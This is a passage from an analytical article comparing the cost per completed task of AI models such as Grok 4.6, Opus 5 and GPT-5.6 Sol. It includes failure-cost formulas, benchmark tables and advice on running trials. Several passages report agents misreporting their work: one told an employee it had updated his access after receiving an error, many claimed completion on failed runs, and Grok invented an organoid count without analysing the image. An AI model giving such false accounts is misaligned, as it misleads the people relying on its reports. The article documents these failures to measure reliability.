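| FrontierCode 1.1 (Extended) | 61.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 56.6 |
| APEX-SWE | 56.4 | 58.8 | none given | 53.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9 | 70 | 73 | 54 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 15.7 |

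Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three of the ten benchmarks and came within two and a half points on five more. Two of its wins, on the office-work tests GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, are effectively ties. A 12-point lead on GDPval-AA means that graders would prefer Grok's file about 52 percent of the time, and AA-Briefcase is even closer. Grok's lead on Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, is proportionally larger, but both models score so low that neither looks ready to do legal work unsupervised.

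DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, which test software engineering and command-line work, are the exceptions. Grok trailed Fable 5 by four points on DeepSWE and by eight on Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 solved about 31 percent more tasks. Those gaps are too large to call near-Fable quality, and a developer who picked Grok for this kind of work would see more failures.

SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have understated its rivals' results. Terminal-Bench's maintainers measured 33.8 percent for Fable 5 and 34.4 percent for Sol, both slightly below the figures in SpaceXAI's table. The cloud company Akash Network pointed out that OpenAI had published lower Intelligence Index scores, 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for Sol, and attributed the difference to settings. The August update to the index is a simpler explanation, since it raised both models' scores by two points. However, SpaceXAI chose which ten benchmarks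 to publish, and the Rails test wasn't among them.

The full claim fits moderate-length coding sessions in Cursor best, because CursorBench 3.2 is the only test here on which Grok both equaled Fable 5 and cost about 85 percent less. Grok also comes close to Fable 5 in quality on office documents and presentations, but the 69 percent saving on the Intelligence Index is a safer estimate for that work than 85 percent. The claim also holds for short questions with little cached text if the two models use similar numbers of tokens. It fails for difficult command-line work because Grok's quality isn't close to Fable 5's.

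### The saving against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Fable 5 was the most expensive model in the August comparison, so the savings from any cheaper model look large against it. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5 on every kind of token, although the two scored within a point of each other on both CursorBench 3.2 and the Intelligence Index. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have cut the CursorBench cost by 52 percent.

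For every dollar a CursorBench task cost on Fable 5, it cost 48 cents on Opus 5, 33 cents on Sol and 16 cents on Grok 4.6. Switching from Fable 5 to Grok 4.6 therefore cut the cost by 84 percent, but switching from Sol cut it by only about half.

| Measure | Saving over Fable 5 | Saving over Opus 5 | Saving over GPT-5.6 Sol at launch prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new input tokens to one output token | 85% | 70% | 73% |
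| CursorBench 3.2 | 84% | 66% | 51% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 69% | 59% | 19% |

Botmonster Tech's *Grok 4.6 undercuts Claude and GPT and still keeps pace* (2026) gives the 59 percent saving over Opus 5 as a factor of 2.4 "per finished task", the same mistake MindStudio made. The 19 percent saving over Sol uses Artificial Analysis's July cost of $1.04 per task, so it is less certain than the others.

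OpenAI's price cut on 21 August further reduced Grok's savings over Sol. If Sol used the same number of tokens as before, its CursorBench cost fell from $5.69 to about $4.44, and Grok's saving fell from 51 to 37 percent. On the index, the cut would have lowered Sol's cost to about $0.75 per task, less than Grok's $0.84.

Sol was already cheaper than Grok on the Rails tasks before the cut. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) puts Sol's cost at about 52 cents a run. Grok's was about 79 cents, judging by a later report from Ruby on Rails that GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, had matched Grok's score at a fifteenth of the cost, or five cents a run.

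## Adding the cost of failed attempts

At August costs, Grok 4.6 was cheaper per completed task than Claude Opus 5 unless Opus succeeded more often and each failure cost the buyer several dollars. If we assume that Opus succeeds on 90 percent of attempts and Grok on 85 percent, Opus becomes cheaper once a failure costs more than about $19. If we assume 80 percent for Grok, the threshold is about $9. With measured success rates, the cheaper model varies by test, and on some tests Opus is cheaper even when failures cost the buyer nothing.

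### The formula and the break-even

A failed attempt costs more than its tokens. Someone has to notice the failure, undo any damage and start again. Call that loss *F*, with *c* again the cost of an attempt and *p* the chance of success. One of the 1/*p* attempts that a customer needs on average is the success, so the other (1 − *p*)/*p* are failures, and

cost per completed task = (*c* + *F*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

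When *F* is zero, this reduces to the earlier *c*/*p* formula. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives that formula for a model answering a single problem and notes that the cost becomes infinite if the model can never solve it.

Setting the formula equal for two models gives the failure cost at which they break even. If model 1 is dearer and more reliable than model 2, it pays once *F* exceeds

(*p*₂*c*₁ − *p*₁*c*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

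Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.84 per attempt for Grok in August and published $2.03 for Opus 5 at max effort on 24 July. If Opus succeeds on 90 percent of attempts and Grok on 85 percent, the two cost the same per success when each failure adds (0.85 × 2.03 − 0.90 × 0.84) ÷ 0.05, or $19.39. If Grok succeeds on only 80 percent, the break-even falls to $8.68.

| Cost of each failure | Opus 5 at 90% | Grok 4.6 at 85% | Grok 4.6 at 80% |
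|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.26 | $0.99 | $1.05 |
| $5 | $2.81 | $1.87 | $2.30 |
| $17 | $4.14 | $3.99 | $5.30 |
| $50 | $7.81 | $9.81 | $13.55 |

The $2.03 figure for Opus is from July. If Opus's cost later fell by 11 percent, the $19 break-even would drop to about $16, and if it rose by 16 percent, the break-even would rise to about $25. Other models' costs changed by these amounts before the Grok launch.

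When attempts cost more, the break-even cost of a failure rises in proportion. On the current index, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 costs $4.68 per task at xhigh effort, and Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5 at $11.82 at max. With the same assumed success rates, Opus would be worth its higher price only if a failure cost more than $117 or $52. On the current tests, both models succeed far less often than assumed, so these figures mainly illustrate how the formula behaves on long jobs.

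Opus costs $1.19 more per attempt than Grok. For a customer who doesn't retry failed tasks, and instead has an employee finish them by hand, the better choice depends on what that employee's time costs. If Opus succeeds 90 percent of the time and Grok 85 percent, Opus is cheaper overall when finishing a failed task costs more than $23.80. If Grok succeeds only 80 percent of the time, the threshold falls to $11.90.

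### PitchBook's case for the dearer model

On 20 July, three weeks before Grok 4.6 came out, PitchBook argued that expensive, reliable models are cheaper once the cost of failures is included. It set that cost at $17 per failure, about ten minutes of an employee's time including overheads. In its example, Claude Opus 4.8 costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, so a completed task costs $2.56. Muse Spark 1.1, a low-priced model from Meta, costs about 13 cents per attempt and succeeds 75 percent of the time, which brings the cost of a completed task to $5.83. Counting only tokens, a completed task would cost 67 cents with Opus and 17 cents with Muse Spark.

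The arithmetic is right, but PitchBook assumed the success rates instead of measuring them, and the result depends on those rates. Under its formula, Grok 4.5 would cost $5.92 at the 75 percent success rate assumed for Muse Spark and $2.10 at Opus's 90 percent, which is less than Opus costs. Muse Spark would match Opus's cost at a success rate of 87.6 percent. PitchBook also puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2.62, six cents more than Opus, and concedes that Opus stays cheaper only because of its assumed higher reliability.

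PitchBook says its conclusion doesn't depend on the $17 figure, because a five-point advantage in reliability covers its extra cost once a failure costs $7.93. That is true if the models really have a five-point advantage. PitchBook says it would change its view if independent tests showed cheap models within two points of the expensive ones at scale.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed a similar measure 11 days later in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She wrote that buyers should count the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. OpenAI sells both premium and cheap models, and she acknowledged that the cheaper one is the better choice when it meets the same standard.

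### When a model keeps failing the same tasks

The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. Suppose instead that a model with an 80 percent success rate always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two, and that the customer gives up on a task after three attempts. Ten tasks then take 14 attempts and produce eight results, or 1.75 attempts per result instead of 1.25, with three times as many failed attempts. If Opus 5 follows the same pattern with a 90 percent success rate, its break-even against Grok falls from about $9 to about $3. PitchBook acknowledges that treating retries as independent makes the cheaper model look better.

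In practice, a model's chance of success seems to vary from task to task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65 percent of attempts. If its odds had been the same on every task, it would almost never have succeeded on all 20 attempts at a task, but it did so on 128 tasks.

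*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested the newer Grok 4.7 as an agent on 70 questions about an archive of scanned financial records, with three attempts at each. Attempts cost $3.55 each and 18.1 percent succeeded, so the simple formula gives $19.61 per success. But Grok solved only 23 of the 70 tasks in any of its three attempts. A customer who stopped work on each task at the first success or the third failure would have paid about $27.50 per solved task, including the cost of failed attempts at the other 47.

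Grok was the most expensive agent in that test, partly because it sent many uncached tokens. It cost 14 times as much per attempt as DeepSeek and succeeded less than half as often, so each success cost at least 28 times as much.

### When nobody notices the failure

A customer can retry a failure only if someone catches it. If no one does, *F* must include the cost of the wrong result's consequences. Suppose a caught failure costs $5, an uncaught one costs $500, and one failure in 20 goes uncaught. The average failure then costs $29.75, which makes Opus 5 cheaper in both earlier examples.

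Checking costs money too, and the customer has to check successes as well as failures. If each check costs *k*, the break-even falls by *k*, because the less reliable model needs more attempts and therefore more checks. A $5 check lowers the $19 break-even to $14.

An agent's claim that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks and checked every claim of completion. Ninety-two percent of the claims came from runs that never passed. Grok 4.6 was one of four models that often waited at least 90 minutes before their first claim. Those four models' averages ranged from 3 to 14 claims per unsolved run, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

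On the office-support tasks, Li and colleagues found many failures that looked like successes. In one, an agent tried to change an employee's access to an application, received an error, but told him it had updated his access. In others, every tool call worked but the agent had changed the wrong record or broken a policy. A manager who reads only the agent's closing message would miss most of these wrong updates. They made up 22.5 percent of failures for the older Grok 4.3 and 2 percent for Opus 5, or about 19 percent and less than 1 percent of all attempts.

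### Measured success rates

Several tests report both success and cost for Grok 4.6 and a rival. The figures below come from Cursor's benchmark and the Ruby on Rails trial, with Cursor's scores treated as success rates.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Rival | When the rival is cheaper per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 70.8% at $2.81 (xhigh) | Opus 5, max: 70.0% at $8.23 | never |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 41.4% at $6.10 (xhigh) | Opus 5, max: 46.6% at $11.95 | when a failure costs over $40 |
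| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% at $5.20 (high) | Opus 5, low: 40.7% at $4.87 | always |
| CursorBench 4.1 | 44.3% at $5.26 (xhigh) | Fable 5.2, low: 53.4% at $4.26 | always |
| Agents on Rails | 83% at $0.79 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 84% at $0.52 | always |

PitchBook's reasoning applies only to the second row, where the rival is both more expensive and more reliable. In the other four rows, one model is both cheaper and more reliable, if only slightly, so the cost of a failure doesn't change which model is better. On version 4.0, Opus justifies its cost at low effort even if failures are cheap, but at max effort only if they are expensive.

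The office-support tasks have the most careful measurements, with 10,140 attempts per model. These measurements cover Opus 5 and Kimi K3 but not Grok 4.6. Li and colleagues estimated costs from token use at September prices. The last column adds PitchBook's figure of $17 per failure.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success, tokens only | With $17 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
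| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | $0.316 | $0.48 | $9.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | $0.086 | $0.13 | $9.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | $0.079 | $0.13 | $10.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | $0.139 | $0.24 | $12.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.4% | $0.063 | $0.44 | $101.67 |

Opus 5 costs more than three times as much per success as GPT-5.4 on tokens alone, but slightly less once the $17 failure cost is included. It becomes cheaper per success than Kimi K3, which had tied with Grok 4.6 on cost per task in August, once a failure costs 98 cents. Against Grok 4.3, the break-even point is less than one cent. These measurements illustrate PitchBook's argument, though Grok 4.6 is a far stronger model than Grok 4.3. The study priced Sol at half of OpenAI's rates after the August cut, but doubling its token cost would add only 13 cents to the last column.

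Success rates don't carry over from one kind of work to another. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business workflows, such as scheduling deliveries and running social media campaigns. Grok 4.6 completed 71.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18.6 percent. Sol would match Grok's token cost per success only if its attempts cost about a quarter as much as Grok's.

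On the command-line tasks, the order reversed. Sol solved 32 of 77 at an estimated $67.60 per attempt, or $163 per solved task. Grok solved at most 12, because it isn't among the five models that Li and colleagues rank above GLM-5.3, which solved 12. Grok's attempts cost an estimated $25.91 each, or at least $166 per solved task. However, the estimate for Sol works out to about $2 per million tokens, half its August input price. At the August price, Sol would have cost about $325 per solved task, and Grok would have been cheaper if it solved at least seven tasks. None of these estimates includes a discount for cached input.

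Failures also add more to a single model's cost per completed task as tasks get longer. In the business workflows, Grok's success rate fell from 90 percent on the shortest group of tasks to 52.4 percent on the longest. At $17 each, failures add $1.89 to the cost of each completed task in the shortest group and $15.44 in the longest, excluding token costs.

The type of work matters at least as much. OpenRouter lists Grok 4.6's results from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks. Grok scored 95.6 percent on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, 53.7 percent on a test of financial analysis and 33.7 percent on tax work. If those scores are success rates and each failure costs $17, failures would add, on average, 78 cents to each completed software repair, $14.66 to each financial analysis and $33.45 to each tax task.

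### Why cheap tokens can produce expensive results

Failed attempts tend to use more tokens than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested five models in seven harnesses on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of robot-control tasks, the median failure cost more than the median success for every agent.

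A less reliable model costs more per solution because it fails more often and its failures raise its average cost per attempt. In the command-line tests, between 83 and 99 percent of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. The first hour accounted for 18 percent of all spending and 58 percent of the solutions, while the third accounted for 51 percent of spending and 21 percent of the solutions. A one-hour limit would have cut the cost per solution by about two thirds, but the tasks that needed longer would have gone unsolved.

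Weaker models can also need more work to reach an answer, whether or not it is correct. In the software-analysis study, GPT-5-nano had the lowest token price but took the most time, averaging 78 calls and 144 minutes per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 56 calls and 47 minutes. *OckBench* (2025) compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on reasoning problems. The small one averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5 percent right, while the largest averaged 26,200 and got 67.5 percent right. The small model used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so it would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than a fourteenth of the largest model's.

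Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) predicted that Sonnet 5, which is cheaper per token than Opus 4.8, would cost more per task once its promotional price ended. The price rise never took effect, so Sonnet 5 stayed cheaper per task.

Models of similar quality can also differ widely in cost. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write training tasks for other models and included the cost of rejected work in the cost of each usable task. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same, 0.184 and 0.177, but one cost 2.3 times as much as the other.

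Paying for more reasoning from the same model doesn't reliably help. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, five times each, both with high effort explicitly requested and with the effort setting left out. The explicit request added about one cent per call. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the estimated cost per correct answer went up.

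### Hallucination

A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, is billed at the same output rate as a correct answer. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, lets models decline to answer. OpenRouter lists Grok 4.6 at 46.2 percent accuracy on this test at xhigh effort, with a non-hallucination rate of 60.3 percent. Among the questions the model didn't get right, the non-hallucination rate is the share on which it avoided giving a false answer.

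Out of 100 questions, Grok answered about 46 correctly, answered 21 falsely and gave no definite answer to the other 32 or so. Nearly a third of its definite answers were wrong. If each false answer cost $17 to find and correct, the errors would add $3.63 per question, or $7.86 per correct answer, to a token bill of perhaps a few cents. The questions are deliberately hard, so everyday work should produce fewer errors, but the gap is large enough that token prices matter little in factual research.

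On this measure, Grok may be safer than the more expensive Opus 5 because it seems more likely to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis put Opus 5's hallucination rate at 50 percent in July, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, while Grok's is just under 40 percent. If both models knew the same share of the answers, Opus would give about 27 false answers per 100 questions and Grok about 21. At $17 per false answer, Opus's additional errors would cost an extra 94 cents per question.

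Wrong actions should be counted separately from wrong answers, because one email to the wrong person could cost a business more than thousands of failed attempts that changed nothing. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks, reports harmful side effects such as misdirected emails alongside completion and cost. Even the best model failed one task in 40.

### When the cheap model wins

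Grok 4.6 compares best on tasks where software can detect a failure immediately and nothing has to be undone, such as coding with thorough automated tests. A failed attempt then costs almost nothing beyond its tokens. In August, an attempt by Opus 5 cost 2.4 times as much as one by Grok, so Opus would have to succeed 2.4 times as often to match Grok's cost per success. That is impossible if Grok succeeds more than 41 percent of the time.

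*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how large a cheaper model's advantage can be when failures carry no charge. It measured the cost per task solved in all three trials. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so on 48.4 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 70.8 percent, but each reliably solved task cost 31 cents with Gemini and $2.67 with Opus.

The advantage can disappear even when errors cost little. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models offered the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. Adding a charge for waiting time, of up to $5 a minute, raised that threshold to about $10.

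Automatic tests also let a customer use both models. If Grok attempts each task first and Opus handles the ones it fails, the average token cost is $0.84 plus 15 percent of Opus's $2.26, or $1.18, at the 85 and 90 percent success rates assumed earlier. Grok alone would cost $0.99, but only if its retries succeeded as often as its first attempts. The tasks Grok fails are probably harder than average for Opus too, so the actual cost of using both would be somewhat above $1.18, though still well below the $2.26 for Opus alone.

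## Measuring the cost on your own work

A trial on about 50 tasks from a buyer's own work is usually enough to show that one model costs twice as much per attempt as another. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate takes nearly 500 tasks. List prices can't replace such a trial, because what buyers pay also depends on how often their prompts hit the cache. This was the main reason the average input prices OpenRouter's customers paid for Grok 4.6 on 6 December 2026 ranged from $0.88 to $1.90 per million tokens.

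### Running the trial

A buyer comparing models should:

1. draw tasks at random from recent work, including dull ones and ones that went wrong
2. decide in advance what counts as success, and check results without knowing which model produced them
3. give every model the same harness, tools, instructions and turn limit
4. run the same tasks on each model at two or more effort settings
5. log new input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning, answers and tool calls for every request
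6. add up the whole bill, including failed attempts, and divide it by the number of successes

The sample should include a larger share of long jobs than the real workload does, because they can make up most of the bill. If a tenth of a company's tasks are agent jobs at $5 each and the rest are questions at 5 cents, the agent jobs account for 92 percent of the cost. A random sample of 50 tasks would contain only about five of them. Testing 25 of each kind, then weighting each average cost by that kind's share of the company's tasks, gives a better estimate.

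The success check has to cover how the model reached its answer. In LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, a trial on biology tasks, Grok 4.6 wrote in over 10 percent of runs that it couldn't see its data, although the files were there. In one such run, it made up a count of 46 viable organoids (small lab-grown tissues) without analyzing the image. A checker who only confirmed that the answer was a plausible number could have passed that run.

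The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In the standard one, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and at high effort it scored 54.8 percent for $40,705. The other harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, and the same model scored 99.9 percent for $18,817. A buyer should therefore run the trial in the harness the company will use in production.

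Output cost alone can be misleading, so total cost is a better basis for comparison. In September, output cost about 22 cents per task on Grok 4.6 and 44 cents on Claude Sonnet 5, both at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. But the total cost per task was $1.86 for Grok and $1.79 for Sonnet, whose cached input is much cheaper. Grok was still the better buy for most purposes because it scored 44 to Sonnet's 32.

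### How many tasks are enough

When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help to separate them. Suppose the models disagree on a share *d* of tasks and their true success rates differ by *g*. The number of tasks that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is roughly

*n* = 8*d* ÷ *g*²

This uses the usual 5 percent significance level, at which two equally good models would look different one time in 20.

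| True gap in success rate | Share of tasks on which the models disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25% | 50 |
| 10 points | 15% | 120 |
| 5 points | 15% | 480 |
| 2 points | 15% | 3,000 |

A model can solve different tasks at different effort settings even when its total score stays the same. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) lists the model's results on the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Grok solved 76 puzzles at high effort and 76 at xhigh, but at each setting it solved nine that it missed at the other, so its results differed on 18 puzzles, or 15 percent.

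A 50-task trial can easily mislead. For example, Claude Opus 5 might solve 45 tasks and Grok 41, which puts Opus ahead by eight percentage points. Six of the tasks might be solved only by Opus and two only by Grok. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split the eight tasks that only one model solved at least that unevenly 29 percent of the time.

For costs, the matching formula is *n* = 8*s*² ÷ *D*², where *D* is the average difference in cost per task and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. In August, Opus 5 cost $1.19 more per task than Grok 4.6. If the standard deviation were $3, detecting that difference would take about 50 tasks, and detecting a 20-cent difference would take 1,800. A few runaway jobs can make *s* large, so it is worth calculating *s* from the first 20 or 30 tasks before deciding how many more to run.

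Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones, but it shows how much luck affects each result. Terminal-Bench has entrants attempt every task five times and publishes error margins with the total bills. One entry from June scored 83.8 percent, give or take 1.2 points, for $553. An entry from May scored 83.1 percent, give or take 1.1 points, for $2,059. The May entry cost nearly four times as much, though the scores are too close to tell which entry did better.

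A trial of 120 tasks, each run on Grok 4.6 at low and high effort and on GPT-5.6 Sol at high and xhigh, would cost about $520 in tokens at September's average costs per task. Checking the 480 results by hand could cost $8,160 if each takes ten minutes, which PitchBook prices at $17, so it is better to choose tasks that software can check.

### What OpenRouter's customers pay

OpenRouter publishes the average price its customers pay beside the list price. The main endpoint for Grok 4.6 carried 81 percent of the model's tokens on 6 December. Customers there paid an average of $0.966 per million input tokens, less than half the list price of $2.00, because 71.9 percent of their input came from the cache. The price list gives almost the same figure:

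0.719 × $0.50 + 0.281 × $2.00 = $0.92

Most of the remaining 4 or 5 cents probably comes from prompts over 200,000 tokens, for which every rate doubles. If those prompts hit the cache as often as the rest, they made up about 5 percent of the input. Customers also paid an average of $6.04 for output listed at $6.00, which supports this explanation.

The same calculation works for the other endpoints and for the launch-day figures that Kharisma recorded. The two endpoints that keep requests in the United States cost 10 percent more for every kind of token.

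| Endpoint and date | Cache hit rate | Input price calculated from the list | Average input price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 12 August | 90.3% | $0.646 | $0.725 |
| Zero data retention, 12 August | 88.0% | $0.680 | $0.781 |
| Main, 6 December | 71.9% | $0.922 | $0.966 |
| Second standard, 6 December | 60.5% | $1.093 | $1.161 |
| First US endpoint, 6 December | 80.3% | $0.875 | $0.876 |
| Second US endpoint, 6 December | 18.3% | $1.898 | $1.899 |

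The two US endpoints have identical list prices, but a billion input tokens cost customers $876 on the first and $1,899 on the second. Customers of both paid exactly the list price for output, so there is no sign of long prompts, and the calculation comes within a tenth of a cent.

The average input price on the main endpoint rose by a third between August and December, although SpaceXAI's rates stayed the same, so a buyer who budgeted from the launch-day figures would have set aside too little. The average rose possibly because developers with long-running agents moved to Grok 4.7. Agents reread long records, so their departure would lower both the hit rate and the share of very long prompts. Both fell from their launch-day levels, when the same calculation puts about 12 percent of input past the threshold. But the August figures cover only the first hours of traffic, which may not have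 been typical.

### Raising the hit rate

Below 200,000 tokens, Grok 4.6's average input price per million tokens is $2.00 minus $1.50 times the hit rate, so each ten-point increase in the hit rate saves 15 cents per million.

The most reliable way to raise the cache hit rate is to keep the opening of the prompt the same across requests. xAI's *Best Practices & FAQ* (2026) recommends putting standing instructions, examples and reference documents first. Putting the current time at the top of the instructions would prevent cache hits, because the time changes with every request. With a 100,000-token record, each turn would then cost 20 cents for input instead of 5.

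The conversation ID that keeps requests on one server goes in the `x-grok-conv-id` header, according to xAI's *Maximizing Cache Hits* (2026). In the newer Responses API, the `prompt_cache_key` field has the same function. A session number from the customer's own software works as the ID if it stays the same throughout the conversation.

Cache misses most often happen because a request leaves out the model's earlier reasoning. Developers can avoid this by sending the encrypted reasoning back with each request, or by giving the ID of the previous response and letting SpaceXAI continue the conversation from there.

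Even careful customers will sometimes miss the cache, because SpaceXAI can delete stored text whenever a server is busy or restarts. Each response includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. If that number stays at zero, xAI advises checking the conversation ID and the order of the messages.

A higher cache hit rate lowers the bill on any of these models, but it also shrinks Grok's price advantage over Opus 5, because cached input costs the same on both. Before cache-write fees, Grok's input costs 59 percent less than Opus's at an 18 percent hit rate, 48 percent less at 72 percent, and 32 percent less at 90 percent. Caching rules differ between providers, so a buyer should measure the hit rate separately for each model.

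### Choosing an effort setting

Most of Grok 4.6's gains come between low and medium effort. Xhigh beats high on four of the seven tests in the table, by two points at most, and scores lower on the other three. The table combines Artificial Analysis's scores, as OpenRouter lists them, with ARC Prize's results on its partly secret set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The costs and times come from Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* and are averages for version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index.

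| | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 3.0% | 13.1% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| τ³-Banking | 38.1% | 44.3% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| GDPval-AA | 46.2% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.6% | 42.1% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 80.7% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
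| Cost per index task | $0.48 | $1.50 | $1.86 | $2.32 |
| Minutes per index task | 3.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 11.5 |

The best effort setting depends on the work. Effort made no real difference to results on questions about long documents, so a company with mostly that kind of work could try low effort first. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model solved almost no tasks at low effort and seven times as many at high effort.

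On Terminal-Bench 2.1, high effort is cheaper per completed task than low effort once a failure costs more than about $3. This estimate assumes that the tasks cost about as much as the August index averages, which were $0.25 at low effort and $0.84 at high.

Lower effort can cost more. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7 percent at max effort for $26,098. A model that does more reasoning at each step may need fewer steps.

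Testing several settings also lets a buyer compare models at equal quality. At its default high effort, Grok 4.6 scored 44 and cost $1.86 per task in September. GPT-5.6 Sol at max scored three points higher for $1.99, and Artificial Analysis found that Sol at xhigh matched Grok's score for $1.18, or 37 percent less. Among cheaper options, GPT-5.6 Luna at max scored 37 for $0.18, while Grok at low scored 35 for $0.48. A buyer considering a lower Grok setting to save money should therefore also test a smaller model at a higher setting.

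Grok 4.7 is worth including in any trial that starts now. On the current index, it scores 31 at low effort for $2.92 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 reaches the same score only at xhigh effort, for $4.68 per task. Raising Grok 4.7 from high to xhigh effort increases its cost from $6.18 to $7.77 per task, but its score on this index stays at 35.

### Two outside trials

LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested Grok 4.6 in 1,716 runs of short biology tasks and published the results the day after the model came out. It found the model roughly level with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but "far cheaper", and the cheapest way to reach that accuracy. Grok 4.6's median amount of reasoning was five to eight times Grok 4.5's. On one of the benchmarks, both versions took 14 turns, so the extra cost there would have come mostly from output.

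The extra reasoning sometimes made the results worse. Grok 4.6 would calculate a sound answer, mark the task as finished, then reopen it and submit a different one. On one task it calculated a threshold of 800 but reported 100. It also scored below Grok 4.5 on SpatialBench, one of the five benchmarks LatchBio names.

LatchBio's trial is good evidence that Grok 4.6 offered strong value on short scientific tasks in August, but weaker evidence about the individual benchmarks. If every task had three runs, as in the examples it describes, and every run was Grok 4.6's, the trial covered 572 tasks, or about 114 per benchmark, which is enough to detect a gap of around ten points. The trial also predates OpenAI's cut to Sol's price and doesn't give the saving in dollars.

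ARC Prize reports that Grok 4.6 solved 87.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at medium effort for $0.30 each, and 67.1 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at xhigh for $0.76 each. At those rates, running the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles once would cost about $120, and the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles about $91. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, Grok scored 2.11 percent at a cost of $5,612.

These results are useful for comparing effort settings, since ARC Prize ran all four on the first two tests. They are a poor guide to what an office or coding job will cost, because the puzzles involve no company files or business software. Still, costs jumped from under a dollar per puzzle to thousands of dollars for one test, so a buyer should set a spending limit before a trial of long tasks.

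### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Prompts drift past 200,000 tokens | output averages more than $6.00 per million tokens |
| The estimate omits tool charges | the invoice is higher than the logged tokens can explain |
| The trial's settings differ from production's | hit rate or reasoning tokens per request change after launch |
| A subscription allowance stands in for the API price | the cost per job falls as the number of jobs rises |

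The first sign is reliable only for requests at standard speed with no regional premium, because priority processing and US endpoints also raise the output price. A log of each prompt's length shows whether length raised the price.

Tool charges can be a large share of the cost of an inexpensive task. Kharisma, who works for a company that sells customer-support software, estimated that a support conversation on Grok 4.6 costs about 1.5 cents in tokens and another cent for search and document retrieval, so counting only tokens would miss 40 percent of the cost. Storing a 50-gibibyte document collection costs another $5 a day, even if nobody searches it.

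A trial can differ from production. An automated test sends each turn as soon as the last one ends, but a real customer might reply hours later, when the stored text may be gone. Repeated attempts at the same task can also reuse text from earlier attempts, which makes the hit rate look too high. Giving each attempt its own conversation ID reduces this effect. The effort setting also needs checking, because Amazon's default is low and SpaceXAI's is high.

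Subscriptions cause the opposite problem, making the model look too cheap. Kharisma lists SuperGrok, a consumer plan that includes Grok 4.6, at $30 a month. Someone who ran 200 jobs on it in a month would calculate a cost of 15 cents per job. Through the API, at the August average of $0.84 per attempt, the same $30 would pay for about 36 attempts.

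## Whether the price can last

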